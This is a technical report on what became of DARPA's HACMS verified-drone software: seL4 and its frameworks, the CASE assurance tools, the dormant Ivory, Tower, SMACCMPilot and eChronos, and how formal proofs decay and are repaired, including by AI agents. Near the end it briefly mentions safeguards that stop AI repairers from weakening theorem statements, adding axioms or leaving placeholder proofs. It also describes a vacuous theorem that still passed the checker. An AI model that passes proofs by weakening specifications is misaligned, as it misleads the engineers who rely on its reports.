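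A ∧ G₁ ∧ G₂ ⇒ R

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". It hands the formula to automatic solvers, which either confirm it or look for a case where it fails. If the designers forget A, for example, a return-to-base plan that crosses a forbidden zone is such a case. A component may have assumptions of its own, and AGREE must also check that the rest of the system satisfies them.

With this method, the solver never has to examine the code inside UxAS or the waypoint manager, but the result holds only if each component meets its contract. Another CASE tool, SPLAT, generated the code for the monitor and the message filters, together with a proof that the code meets its contract. The result also requires that UxAS cannot bypass the monitor, which is why seL4's separation matters.

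Resolute tracks the whole assurance argument. CASE's analysis tools searched the drone's design for weaknesses and turned them into requirements, such as rejecting malformed messages from the ground station. Each requirement became a claim in Resolute. The engineers linked the claims to evidence, which could be a result from AGREE or a fact about the design, such as the presence of a filter on a particular connection. They could rerun Resolute's check at any time to see which requirements lacked support. If someone later removed the filter, the claim that depended on it would lose its evidence, whereas an assurance argument in an ordinary document would stay the same until a person noticed the problem.

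### Where CAmkES did not fit the design language

CAmkES connected these designs to the kernel. An engineer describes a system's components and their connections, and CAmkES generates the code that joins them into a working seL4 system. The CASE engineers described their designs in AADL, the architecture language that HACMS had also used, and found that CAmkES and AADL differed on some basic points.

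One was the direction of communication. A connection in an AADL design can run one way, from a sender to a receiver, and tools that trace information flow rely on that. CAmkES had no true one-way connection. A receiver that can change memory the sender reads can pass information back to the sender, and an analysis of the design will miss the leak because the design shows the connection as one-way. The engineers extended CAmkES so that the sender can write to the shared memory but the receiver can only read it, and seL4 enforces this restriction.

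AADL and CAmkES also differed in timing. An AADL component starts at regular intervals or when a message arrives. Its inputs then stay fixed until it finishes, and other components receive its outputs only at the end. AGREE's contracts make sense only if the inputs stay fixed in this way. CAmkES handled tasks differently, so the team had to extend both its treatment of tasks and its use of seL4's scheduler. Each isolated process could still contain only one task.

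Belt and colleagues also mention gaps between seL4 and ordinary engineering work such as analysing hazards, checking that tasks meet their deadlines and tracing code back to requirements. Filling these gaps is less interesting mathematically, but an aircraft company would have to do it before using seL4 in a product.

The team filled many of them with HAMR, a tool that generates code and kernel settings from AADL models. HAMR does the job Trusted Build did in HACMS, but it also produces proof artifacts to show that the generated system matches the model. The guarantee covers information that passes between components but not what happens inside them.

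HACMS had therefore ended with tools that its own specialists could use on a few vehicles, and much of CASE went into making them work together. The original sponsor paid for this further development, and the original team did part of it. Belt and colleagues report that several industry partners were applying HAMR, but the US Army, the Air Force Research Laboratory, DARPA and the Department of Homeland Security were paying for those projects. AGREE and Resolute have had successor funding, but there is no clear sign yet that an outside organisation maintains either tool for its own use.

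BriefCASE remains available. In November 2025, the seL4 Foundation's developer page, *Tools, Frameworks & Languages*, listed it as an open-source package from CASE. The page marks CAmkES, but not BriefCASE, as the Foundation's own project.

### CAmkES and its replacement

CAmkES is still maintained. The seL4 Foundation released version 3.13.0 in July 2026 (*July 2026 Releases of seL4, Microkit, CAmkES, capDL, and Rust support*, 2026) and version 3.13.1 later that year. Both work with software written for the previous version.

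The Foundation nevertheless plans to replace CAmkES with Microkit, a simpler framework that it adopted in September 2023. Microkit grew out of Laot, a device that protects utilities' control systems from internet attacks. Australian Defence funded Laot, so the replacement for CAmkES also depended on government money, from a separate source. Microkit's design proposal, the seL4 Foundation's *The seL4 Microkit*, acknowledges the risk of adding another framework when developers already struggled to choose among the existing ones.

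One reason to keep CAmkES is that Microkit works only with the MCS version of the kernel. In 2025 the Foundation still advised developers to use CAmkES if they needed a feature that Microkit lacked or if Microkit's kernel versions did not meet their verification requirements. The correctness proof for MCS now exists on RISC-V, but PROVERS is paying for the 64-bit Arm version. Many drones and other embedded systems use Arm processors, so how soon their makers can leave CAmkES without giving up the kernel's proof depends partly on DARPA funding.

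CAmkES thus has a steward and a planned end, which gives existing users time to prepare. This is much better for them than neglect, but they will have to pay for the move to Microkit themselves.

### INSPECTA and the RapidEdge simulation

Of the several teams in PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), INSPECTA (Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications) is the one that continues the work of HACMS and CASE. It includes Collins Aerospace and the UNSW group. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Real-world engagement*, UNSW's part is to develop LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 and Microkit, and a repeatable process for verifying its components.

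INSPECTA has two test platforms, one open and one restricted. Anyone can work on the open platform, which DornerWorks, a Foundation member, develops and supports. The restricted platform uses RapidEdge, Collins' own software for running missions with several small unmanned aircraft. An operator gives RapidEdge a goal, and the aircraft jointly plan how to achieve it. Customers normally run RapidEdge under Linux, and existing deployments do not need seL4.

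*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, September 2025) reported the first integration of seL4 and RapidEdge. Part of RapidEdge ran, with no changes to its code, in a virtual machine on top of seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission with several aircraft. In this hardware-in-the-loop simulation, a development board ran seL4 and the virtual machine, while other computers simulated everything else, including the aircraft and their sensors. The simulated aircraft behaved as real ones had in an earlier flight demonstration.

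The engineers simplified the test in several ways. RapidEdge needs more than one processor core to run at full speed, but seL4's multicore support was still under development, so they put only part of RapidEdge on the board with seL4. Two of RapidEdge's applications did not fit on the single core and ran in the simulation instead. The board had the same processor as Collins' flight hardware, but the team postponed the move to the flight hardware itself because it was about to change.

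A virtual machine on seL4 can reach only what its designers explicitly connect it to, and here they gave it one connection. This isolation would limit the damage if an attacker took over RapidEdge, but it does not prove that RapidEdge chooses safe routes or handles its messages correctly. HACMS had isolated the Linux software on its quadcopter in the same way and tested the arrangement in flight.

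The software in the 2025 result matters more than the setting, which may make the result look like a step backwards. Unlike the HACMS test vehicles, RapidEdge is a product line with its own users. The remaining work includes supporting several cores, choosing between CAmkES and Microkit, and moving to the new flight hardware. Collins also plans to add firewalls and monitors around the virtual machine, much like those in the CASE drone. Cofer's slides mention a system model with formal properties on the open platform but do not name AGREE or Resolute, so it is unclear how much of either tool INSPECTA still uses.

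### Money aimed at adoption

DARPA has also paid for work meant to help other people use seL4, and Martin lists six such projects. In one, Real-Time Innovations contributed an open-source, secure version of its commercial message-passing software. In another, Galois explored how to connect seL4 to networks. Others extended the kernel's proofs or used seL4 as a test case for new tools, including one for repairing proofs.

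The most relevant of the six was a US centre of excellence for seL4. Intelligent Automation, which later traded as BlueHalo, set it up with money from DARPA's small-business programme. Inknowvation, which publishes details of such awards, lists $1,465,629 for the second phase. Intelligent Automation argued that the centre was needed because American developers lived too far from the Australian experts, had trouble working with them on export-controlled technology, and often came across outdated copies of seL4. It promised training, outreach, innovation, development and maintenance.

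This is the clearest example of DARPA funding that included upkeep. But the award was temporary, and the company was supposed to turn the centre into a self-sustaining non-profit. It is unclear whether it ever did. Martin credits the centre with training materials, a collection of example code and an annual summit. The summit has continued with other funders. In 2026 the Foundation ran it with sponsorship from UNSW, Proofcraft, DornerWorks and Riverside Research, an American non-profit that works on national security.

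DARPA's more recent efforts include the Resilient Software Systems Capstone, which involves the MQ-9 drone and other military platforms, and an associated Accelerator. Putting verified software on a working aircraft would be a much better test of adoption than putting it on another research vehicle. But a program that pays to install the software does not necessarily pay to maintain it. To maintain it, the office responsible for the aircraft would have to fund seL4, its proofs and the surrounding tools from its own support budget, and keep funding them after DARPA's money ends.

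### How much of this is transition?

DARPA says the HACMS tools "transitioned" to government and industry, which could mean use in the field, commercial products or more research. The evidence for each is very different.

The best example of use in the field is Australian. In 2021 Heiser told CSIRO's chief executive that the Australian Army used secure communication devices from the Canberra company Penten every day, and that the devices contained seL4. He repeats the claim in microkerneldude's *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021). His slides date the first defence products with seL4 to about 2018. Heiser had an obvious interest in showing that people used the kernel, but he named the company and the user. The example is weaker as evidence for HACMS itself, because Penten could have started from the 2014 open-source release and Heiser does not connect its devices to anything DARPA paid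 for.

Several companies sell products built on or for seL4, such as Kry10's operating system and a DornerWorks tool for setting up virtual machines. In 2021 the electric-car makers NIO and Li Auto both described plans to build vehicle software on seL4. Because these were statements about development from members of the seL4 Foundation, they do not establish that either company had cars on the road with seL4 at the time. The companies again took up the kernel, and none of them mentioned AGREE, Resolute or the software from the HACMS vehicles.

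Most of the work that can be traced directly to HACMS was done under research contracts. CASE, PROVERS and several of the projects on Martin's list used DARPA money to extend its tools, often at the same companies and universities. This work maintained and improved the tools, and without it AGREE and Resolute might well have fallen out of use, as the quadcopter's software did. DARPA can fairly count it as a return on HACMS, but it is weak evidence of transition, because the tools still depend on the agency that first paid for them. RapidEdge could change that. Collins already has users for it, and if one of them flies it on seL4 and pays for the updates, the kernel will have moved from a DARPA research team into a product line.

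## Which HACMS results stopped being maintained?

Unlike seL4, the four main parts of the HACMS quadcopter's software appear to be dormant. Galois made three of them: Ivory, a language for safe embedded code; Tower, a language for combining Ivory programs into a real-time system; and SMACCMPilot, the autopilot built from both. Trustworthy Systems and the company Breakaway Consulting made the fourth, a small operating system called eChronos. The code for Ivory and eChronos is still available to download, but their latest known releases date from 2019.

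### How Galois built Ivory into Haskell

An Ivory program is also a program in Haskell, an established general-purpose language. Running it produces C code, which an ordinary C compiler turns into software for the aircraft. Galois could build Ivory quickly because Haskell already had the tools to read and check programs. *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs* (Hickey, Pike and colleagues, 2014) puts the first version at about six engineer-months and 6,000 lines of Haskell.

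GHC, the main Haskell compiler, checks the type of every value before a program runs. Ivory's designers wrote facts about memory into these types, including the length of the array that an index belongs to. If the drone's designers enlarged the buffer of `put` from 64 to 128 bytes and forgot to change the index, GHC would reject the program because the two lengths no longer matched.

Ivory's types also record where memory is. In C, a programmer can mistakenly return the address of a function's temporary memory, which disappears when the function finishes, and later code then reads whatever has replaced the original contents. Ivory gives each function's temporary memory its own label and does not allow that label in the type of the function's result, so GHC catches the mistake as a type error. Other types show whether a block of code can return early, break out of a loop or reserve memory.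 Programmers can use them to ensure that the drone's main control loop contains no statement that would end it.

These types cannot catch some errors, such as the sum o + m in `put` wrapping round to zero. Ivory's compiler adds a check for this to the generated C, and the programmer decides what happens if the check fails. During testing, Galois made a failed check stop the program in a debugger.

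In *Guilt Free Ivory*, Elliott, Pike and colleagues (2015) modeled Ivory in Isabelle. They proved that a correctly typed program in the model can always take its next step and remains correctly typed after each one. In the process, they found minor bugs in how they had expressed Ivory's rules in GHC's types. But the proof covers a model of the language, not the compiler that generates the C code, so Ivory never had the level of assurance that CompCert offers.

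Galois used GHC's type checker for Ivory instead of writing its own, which made Ivory dependent on extensions to GHC's type system that were recent at the time. Someone would have to keep Ivory working as GHC changed.

### Tower and the autopilot

Tower takes a list of tasks and the channels between them. In a blinking-light example from Hickey and colleagues, one task computes every 100 milliseconds whether the light should be on and sends the result through a channel. A second task receives the result and turns the light on or off. Tower generates the code that runs the tasks and carries the messages, either for eChronos or for FreeRTOS, another open-source operating system. It can also describe the design in AADL for other tools to analyse. The set of tasks and channels cannot change while the system runs, which makes it easier to work out how much memory the system needs and whether every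 task will finish on time.

By 2014 SMACCMPilot had 30 tasks and 47 channels. Its application and hardware code came to about 13,000 lines, nearly all in Ivory, and a program generated another 10,000 lines to pack and unpack radio messages. Together these produced about 48,000 lines of C. Hickey and colleagues report that the languages took 14 engineer-months and the autopilot took 22.

The SMACCMPilot team worked quickly, given that it had to create a new autopilot and two new languages. ArduPilot, a popular open-source autopilot, had more than 60,000 lines of C++, though it also supported at least four kinds of hardware and had more autonomous functions than SMACCMPilot. SMACCMPilot still used about 10,000 lines of ArduPilot's C++ to combine sensor readings, and Ivory's guarantees did not cover that code.

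The developers particularly valued finding errors early. A complete build took more than seven minutes, but GHC reported type errors almost at once. They also liked being able to change the compiler, and when a kind of bug appeared several times, they altered the language to rule it out. This works well when the people who write a compiler also use it. An outsider who finds a fault in Ivory today would probably have to learn how its compiler works and fix it without help.

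Other difficulties would also be worse for outsiders. GHC reported mistakes in terms of Haskell's types, so a call with the wrong number of arguments could produce an obscure message. If a programmer forgot to add a function to the compiler's list, the error appeared only near the end of the long build. The generated code contained about 2,500 safety checks that nobody had proved would always pass. The team tried a model checker early on, but it could not analyze the whole autopilot as the code grew, and many checks depended on what the hardware might send.

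Boeing still managed to use Ivory for part of STANAG 4586, a communications standard for uncrewed aircraft. Elliott and colleagues reported that there were well over 100,000 lines of Ivory by 2015, and they knew of a few small projects by other developers. In Haskell Embedded's *How I Got Here (i.e. to using Haskell for embedded code)* (2015), an engineer describes finding Ivory after looking for a way to generate embedded code. Atom, a similar language, had seemed too narrow to the engineer, who called Ivory "something very powerful for my own use-case".

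### The last release of Ivory

Galois first published Ivory on Hackage, the public archive of Haskell packages, in March 2014. Galois' *ivory 0.1.0.0* (2014) accepted version 4.6 of GHC's standard library but not 4.7, so Ivory needed an update to support the library's next version. Lee Pike, one of Ivory's designers, uploaded Galois' *ivory 0.1.0.5* (2016) four months before HACMS ended.

Eric Mertens then took over at least some of the work. He revised that package's entry in August 2017 and uploaded version 0.1.0.9 on 5 April 2019. Maintenance of Ivory therefore continued for two years after the program ended, and changes in its requirements suggest that part of the work was keeping up with GHC.

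Version 0.1.0.9 of Ivory was still the latest on Hackage in August 2026. The package page, Galois' *ivory*, shows one build report, for a successful build on the day of the upload. Nobody had reported a later build to Hackage, so the page doesn't show whether Ivory builds with newer compilers. The page still names the original maintainers. Its source code link points to version 0.1.0.4, five releases behind, and Galois' *ivory examples* (2016), a companion package for learners, is more than two years older than the current library. Hackage counted 24 downloads of Ivory in 30 days, but it is unclear how many were by people who used it.

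Activity on GitHub, where Galois keeps the source code, had also stopped by 2024. A 2024 snapshot of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / GaloisInc / ivory issue stats* lists 59 issues and 41 proposed code changes over the project's life, none of them from the previous twelve months.

The public version of Ivory is dormant, judging by its release history, but Galois has not formally retired it. In August 2026, Galois still listed Ivory among its most popular repositories. It had marked HaLVM, an older Haskell project, as archived, but not Ivory. A company may be maintaining a private copy.

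Galois has continued to maintain other tools. Good First Issue's *Repository di GaloisInc*, an index of open-source projects, shows changes in May 2026 to the parser tool DaeDaLus and to Cryptol, a language for cryptography. Cryptol, like Ivory, is written in Haskell, so Galois presumably had people who could update Ivory. It probably lacked a customer or contract that needed the work.

### Could a newcomer build the autopilot?

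Public accounts of HACMS describe the quadcopter's software as open source. That description is accurate, but it promises less than a newcomer might expect.

*EmbeddedHaskell*, a guide by the Czech hackerspace Base48, lists six Galois repositories for Ivory, Tower and SMACCMPilot. Besides this code, a newcomer needs a C compiler for ARM chips and a version of GHC with matching libraries. Haskell programmers often get a matching set from Stackage, which publishes collections of packages that build together. No current collection included Galois' *ivory* in November 2025, according to the package's Stackage page.

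The newcomer could try to assemble the libraries by hand. Ivory 0.1.0.9 accepts only versions of th-abstraction below 0.3. That library hides differences between GHC releases, so an old copy is unlikely to work with a new compiler. A Haskell specialist could probably recreate a setup from 2019, or loosen the version limits and fix whatever broke. For a drone engineer who knows only C, either job could take longer than writing the application.

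Anyone who wanted to fly SMACCMPilot would also have to find the original hardware or write drivers for something else. The autopilot ran on a flight-control board from the PX4 project, and the research quadcopter was an Iris+ from 3D Robotics with a second computer for seL4. It is unclear what happened to the program's own quadcopters.

Documentation is scattered too. Pike (2013) announced a website for SMACCMPilot that described the technology and linked to the code, and Trustworthy Systems' HACMS page still directs readers there for the quadcopter's software. Package pages and papers from 2014 to 2016 give three addresses for information about Ivory. Someone has to keep paying for each of these domain names, whereas GitHub hosts public code for free.

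Galois' *HACMS*, still online in July 2026, describes SMACCMPilot as "alpha-quality" and says that work will continue "for the next few years". The text seems to date from about 2014, and a reader who missed that could easily think the project is still active. Tower and SMACCMPilot depend on Ivory, so they are also dormant unless someone maintains them privately.

### A hackerspace in Brno

The clearest example of volunteer work on these tools comes from Base48, a non-profit workshop in Brno, Czech Republic. Members of its DistRap (Distributed Rapid Prototyping) project used Ivory and Tower for hardware unrelated to military aircraft.

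DistRap published LambdaDrive, experimental software for controlling brushless electric motors. DistRap also had a library for CANopen, a protocol that devices such as motors and sensors use to communicate. Base48's guide lists a beehive monitor and an adapter for connecting a computer to a CAN network among its other local projects. LambdaDrive's instructions, *CANOpen BLDC controller firmware, experimental version of ODrive Firmware*, describe small test programs for reading the motor's position and generating the signals that drive it. These programs suggest that LambdaDrive was an early prototype, but it took Ivory well beyond the uses Galois had planned.

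The guide may be as useful as the code, because it lets a beginner try Tower without a drone. It explains how to install the tools, build a communication test for an inexpensive development board, load the test and check that the board responds. The reader still has to download Ivory and Tower from Galois, so any problems with the original code remain. The guide also links to a September 2016 post about Ion, another experimental language that generates its code through Ivory, so somebody was still editing the guide then or later.

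DistRap has its own fork of Ivory, a separate copy that its members can change. It is unclear what they changed or when they last worked on it. Volunteers kept up the work while the group was using Ivory, but there is not enough evidence to say that they maintain it now.

### eChronos

eChronos is meant for chips too simple for seL4, such as those in medical implants and basic industrial controllers. Engineers select the features that a device needs, and the build leaves out the rest.

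According to Trustworthy Systems' *The eChronos project @ TS and Breakaway*, the group completed its first formal specification of eChronos in November 2012. By April 2013 it had proved that the specification shared processor time fairly and handled signals between tasks correctly. It began verifying the C code against the specification in October 2013, but its news includes no report of a finished proof.

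In August 2016 the group published a proof about scheduling with interrupts. Interrupts make such proofs difficult because they can arrive between almost any two steps of a task. For each step, the proof has to show that whatever the system relies on at that point remains true after an interrupt.

The eChronos project's last news item is a talk from January 2018 about support for memory protection, which the version on the quadcopter lacked. The *eChronos* entry in OSRTOS, a third-party directory, lists version 3.0.5 as the last update, dated 12 June 2019. This is weak evidence for the exact date, but it agrees with the rest of the record. The project's page at Trustworthy Systems now lists its staff only as past members, although it still invites companies to ask about commercial licences.

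The licence may have discouraged adoption of eChronos. Trustworthy Systems released it under the AGPLv3, which requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to offer the whole program's source under the same terms. On a small chip, the operating system and the application usually form one program, so a manufacturer would probably have had to release its own code or negotiate a separate licence. No company is known to have done either, and eChronos is dormant.

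### Replacements and unfinished business

Some HACMS tools fell out of use because better ones replaced them. Trusted Build is probably dormant, but people can instead use HAMR, its successor from the CASE program. Trustworthy Systems also moved from HACMS to CASE. June Andronick, first author of the eChronos scheduling proof, later co-founded the verification company Proofcraft.

Ivory also has a plausible replacement in Rust, another memory-safe language. Galois' engineers knew about Rust but built Ivory partly because they wanted to use Haskell to generate repetitive code. Rust has since become mainstream, and the seL4 Foundation now releases support for it alongside the kernel. A company that wants memory-safe embedded software no longer has much reason to revive Ivory, unless it already has Ivory code or wants Ivory's link to Tower and AADL.

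It is less clear what happened to the Ground Team's Mixed-Assurance Software Toolchain, which nine organisations worked on, including HRL, Galois and several universities. Trustworthy Systems' page on HACMS links to code for seL4, eChronos and the quadcopter, but not to the toolchain. A public copy may not exist, though HRL or the Army may still have the toolchain. It is equally unclear what happened to a method for generating device drivers from formal specifications, which Trustworthy Systems also worked on during HACMS.

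SMACCMPilot had arguably done its job as a research vehicle by the final demonstration in 2017. DARPA had paid for a test of its methods, and a drone that no one needed to fly was a poor candidate for permanent maintenance. Hickey and colleagues, however, had planned to add hardware, sensors and controllers until SMACCMPilot could compete with other autopilots, and they hoped that open-source releases would attract a wider community. The few outside projects that followed used Ivory and Tower for other devices, and none is known to have taken over the autopilot.

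## Why does a proof stop checking after its authors leave, and can AI repair it?

The files of a dormant proof stay the same, but the proof assistant, libraries and solvers used to check them keep changing. Proofs in active use break for the same reasons, but somebody repairs the breakages as they occur. After a program ends, they pile up until a newcomer has to repair several years of them at once.

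The best recent figures on how often upgrades break proofs come from mathematics. *Lean Pool* (Ilin 2026) describes an archive of 211 independent Lean projects, about 3.2 million lines in all, which AI agents keep working as Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, change. Across the six upgrades for which Ilin reports figures, the share of projects that failed to compile under the new version before anyone edited them ranged from 3 of 148 to 44 of 59. In the latest upgrade, 97 of 191 failed. Ilin acknowledges that AI wrote almost all of the paper, so the figures need some caution. Each figure also covers only a single step between neighbouring versions, and a proof left alone since 2017 would have to get through many.

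Researchers also re-run verification artifacts at publication. TACAS, a conference on verification tools, has evaluated artifacts since 2018, according to *Reproduction Report for SV-COMP 2023* (2023). But evaluators test them while the authors can still answer questions, so the results are little evidence of how artifacts age.

### Names, tactics and solvers

According to Isabelle's change log, one release renamed the lemma `Inf_Sup` to `Inf_eq_Sup`, so every script that cited the old name needed an edit. Software can make some of these edits. When three commands for stating theorems merged into one, `schematic_goal`, the developer wenzelm recorded a tool that updates old files.

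Changes to tactics, the commands that carry out proof steps, are harder to repair. Isabelle's change log also marks a new implementation of the `moura` tactic as incompatible with the old one. An old script still calls the tactic by the right name, but the new version may leave a different goal for the next command, and the failure can appear several lines after its cause. *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers* (Luan, Sanan and colleagues, 2025) describes such incompatibilities in Isabelle as frequent and attributes them to the growing size and complexity of formal proofs.

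Some scripts hand a goal to an SMT solver, a program that searches automatically for a proof or a counterexample. These solvers are unstable, meaning that a logically insignificant change can turn a quick success into a timeout. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) reports that large verification projects, including some at Microsoft and Amazon, have had this problem. The paper describes one measure of instability that scores a successful run as its running time and a failed run as twice the time limit, then takes the typical distance of the scores from their median.

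*A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) traces one common cause of proof instability to the way solvers use statements about all values. A solver tries such a statement on particular values, and each attempt can produce new values to try. To avoid continuing endlessly, the solver counts how many steps each value is from the original problem. In several leading solvers, this count can depend on the order in which the solver works, so a trivial edit may make the solver postpone or skip a step that the proof needs. The paper's new counting method, built into the solver Z3, removed 94 percent of the instability in outcomes on the unstable part of a standard benchmark. An old proof benefits only after someone moves it to the new Z3 and confirms that everything else still works.

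### Missing tools and hardware

Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, can pass difficult goals to Isabelle. *Isabelle/HOL driver does not work*, a report to Frama-C's developers, describes a user's attempt to do this in version 26.0 with a small lemma about the length of a list. Frama-C should have generated files for an Isabelle proof, but it generated none, gave no error message and reported the result as "Unknown". The connection between the two tools had stopped working, though the lemma and Isabelle itself may have been fine.

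Developers also remove components on purpose. Isabelle's developers dropped their copy of Z3 for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors, calling it "unreliable, unstable". Anyone whose proof called that copy had to find another solver or another machine. Ivory ran a similar risk because it depended on recent extensions to GHC.

A new major version of a proof assistant can leave whole libraries unconverted. In the mailing-list discussion *Questions on proof assistants*, a contributor wrote in 2020 that he believed nobody had converted the Lean 2 libraries to Lean 3. This is weak evidence, since he said someone who knew Lean should confirm it, but the discussion shows that people were already worried about the move to Lean 4.

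People can check a proof on almost any computer, so losing the original hardware does not directly break it. But without it, they can't test whether the proof's model matches the hardware. For example, HACMS researchers could not recalculate the time limit on seL4 operations for newer ARM chips.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, on a model of a RISC-V computer. To check the model, they ran short programs on an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor design, and recorded a 4-kilobyte page of memory after each run. They then proved that the model could produce every result they had observed. If the board goes out of production, the recordings remain, but nobody can use the board to investigate a new doubt about the model.

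### Changes in the code and the team

Code can also gain features that its proof does not cover. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. According to *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), its original proof did not cover data that a program changes after creating it. Such changes can make an old object point to a younger one, and a collector that examines old and young objects separately has to track those pointers. The developers therefore had to extend the proofs to cover the code that tracks them, which they did with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

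Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a more extreme version of this problem because they verified xv6's compiled program rather than its source code. A small edit to the source can change instructions and addresses throughout the compiled program, and the proofs then have to change too. They doubt human engineers would have been willing to repair everything after each recompilation.

When a proof's authors leave, their successors lose the reasons behind it. seL4's scripts are especially hard to read without those reasons. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these scripts list commands, while much of the reasoning appears only in the intermediate goals that Isabelle displays as it runs them. Once a script fails, a newcomer can't see any goals past that point. The script also doesn't record which other approaches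 its author tried. The xv6 team kept notes on failed approaches alongside the proofs, mainly to keep its AI agents from trying them again, and a human successor would need the same notes.

### One lemma and its repair

Suppose the programmers of the drone's `put` function give its length test a definition of its own:

fits(o, m) means o + m ≤ 64

A lemma called in_bounds states that if fits(o, m) holds and k < m, then o + k < 64. Its script has two steps. It uses a library lemma to get o + k < o + m from k < m. It then takes o + m ≤ 64 directly from fits and joins the two inequalities:

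o + k < o + m ≤ 64

The programmers then learn that o + m can wrap round to zero on the drone's processor, and they change the definition to the safer test:

fits(o, m) means m ≤ 64 and o ≤ 64 − m

The lemma is still true, but the script fails at its second step, which relies on getting the inequality o + m ≤ 64 from fits. Instead, fits now provides m ≤ 64 and o ≤ 64 − m. To repair the script, an engineer adds m to both sides of the second inequality, which gives o + m ≤ (64 − m) + m. Because m ≤ 64, the right-hand side equals 64. This restores the missing inequality, and the rest of the script can run as before.

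The lemma needs the condition m ≤ 64 because subtraction on natural numbers in Lean and Isabelle stops at zero, so 64 − 100 is 0. Without the condition, a fragment with o = 0 and m = 100 would pass the test, and the lemma would be false. If the original author didn't leave a comment explaining this, a newcomer might think the condition is redundant, delete it, and spend days trying to prove a false lemma.

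The engineer could also add o + m ≤ 64 to the lemma's assumptions. Isabelle or Lean would accept this repair immediately, but it would be a bad one because the lemma would no longer establish that the drone's own test keeps the write inside the buffer.

### Proofs that check but describe the wrong system

Unlike a failed proof, which produces an error message, a proof that describes the wrong system can keep passing the checker for years, as the whole-number proof of `put` would have.

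Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly overlooked a problem of this kind. Towards the end of their project, they asked an AI agent to confirm that all the planned work was complete, and it replied that crash safety was not. A design document included, among many minor details, a note that the crash-safety theorem was vacuous. The theorem assumed that after every reboot the disk contained a fresh copy of the original files, rather than whatever the crash had left behind. Rocq accepted the proof because it correctly proved the theorem as stated, even though that theorem was irrelevant to real crashes.

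Moving a proof to another tool can also introduce errors into the model the proof relies on. The xv6 team later moved its whole development from Rocq to Lean, using versions of the same official RISC-V model. In that model, a condition of the form "A and B" skips B if A is false. The Lean version evaluated B anyway, including any changes B made to the processor's state. An agent found the error during the move. Otherwise, the team could have completed a valid proof about a processor that doesn't follow the RISC-V specification.

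### What upkeep costs

Published sizes for seL4's proof depend on the date and what people count. He et al. give more than 100,000 lines of proof script. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives about 200,000, for 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The 2014 figure of 480,000 lines includes specifications. If the first proofs took 20 person-years, each person-year covered roughly 435 lines of C.

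It is unclear how much effort it takes to maintain seL4's proofs each year, or how much a typical change requires. Zhang and colleagues note only that changes to the kernel create new proof obligations and add to the human effort. An estimate based on the number of changed lines of C would probably be misleading, because the effort depends on how many proofs rely on whatever changed. In the xv6 project, changing existing specifications took longer than any other part of the proof work, because each change could affect many files.

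Upgrades to the Lean archive give a rough idea of how large routine repairs are. Ilin counts 5,951 lines added or removed across 639 files in the latest upgrade. That is about 0.2 percent of the archive, although half its projects had failed to compile. The first of the six upgrades changed 25,583 lines, though the archive was much smaller then. Both counts include tidying up, and nobody recorded the money or human hours spent.

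### Freezing the tools or keeping up with them

One defence is to store a proof with the exact versions of all the tools that checked it. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) did this for an experiment on AI repair of Isabelle proofs. It specified the Isabelle version and archived the original files, the AI system's proposals and Isabelle's output, so other researchers can repeat the checks even if the AI service has changed or closed. The Palomar Registry does something similar for Lean. It keeps each verified version, and authors must resubmit their work to update it.

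Freezing the environment is the easier defence, and it preserves the old result well. It also helps with repairs, because a newcomer can run the old script one command at a time and see the intermediate goals. But it isolates the proof from newer work. *Lean Refactor* (2026) left research-level projects out of a test across Lean versions because each project compiled only with its own version. Freezing also preserves errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a fault in the official RISC-V model that allowed one processor core to restore a memory mapping that another core had just removed. The model's developers agreed it was an error, but a copy frozen before the correction would still contain it.

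The other defence is continuous checking, in which maintainers re-run the proofs as the tools change and repair whatever breaks. In Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, authors contribute finished developments, reviewers examine them, and maintainers keep them working with new versions of Isabelle. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) mentions tools that automatically test how a change to Isabelle would affect the projects that depend on it. Developers can therefore see what a change breaks while they still remember its details, and an old entry gets many small repairs instead of one large one.

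Continuous checking needs computers, people and rules about what to keep. A clean build of the Lean archive took an hour on a 16-processor machine. Mathlib relies on human reviewers, and Ilin blames their strictness for its slow growth. His own archive accepts only finished projects under two permissive licences. It has removed two projects, one because of a threshold on project size and the other because it contained textbook material. A government proof that few people use might be rejected or later removed.

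For a program that is about to end, I would use both freezing and continuous checking. Freezing everything on the last day costs little and preserves the evidence for the program's claims. Continuous checking is worth paying for when someone expects to change the software, as seL4's users do, because a frozen proof covers only the old version.

### What AI systems have repaired

Two of the projects in the table asked AI systems to prove existing seL4 theorems again. The other three include repairs to proofs that had stopped checking, so the success rates are not comparable.

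| Work | Task | AI system | Success | Reported effort | Protection for the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Prove 660 seL4 theorems | A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on seL4 proofs | 51.67% | Small enough to run locally | Fixed theorem statements; no placeholder proofs |
| He and colleagues | Prove theorems from an seL4 benchmark | Small models trained on seL4 proofs, with a search program | Up to 77.6% | 79.8% less proof-writing effort for experts working with the system | Fixed theorem statements |
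| Woodcock and colleagues | Repair 12 failed Isabelle proofs, in 180 runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 138 runs | 1.98 million tokens | Separate check on every protected character |
| Ilin | Repair 97 Lean projects after an upgrade | Coding agents | 95 first-round jobs | Costs not logged | Checks for new axioms and unfinished proofs |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | Verify xv6, then repair its proofs after each recompilation | Claude Code | All proofs, each time | 102 days for the project; several hours per repair | A fixed main theorem, a report of its axioms, and separate specification files |

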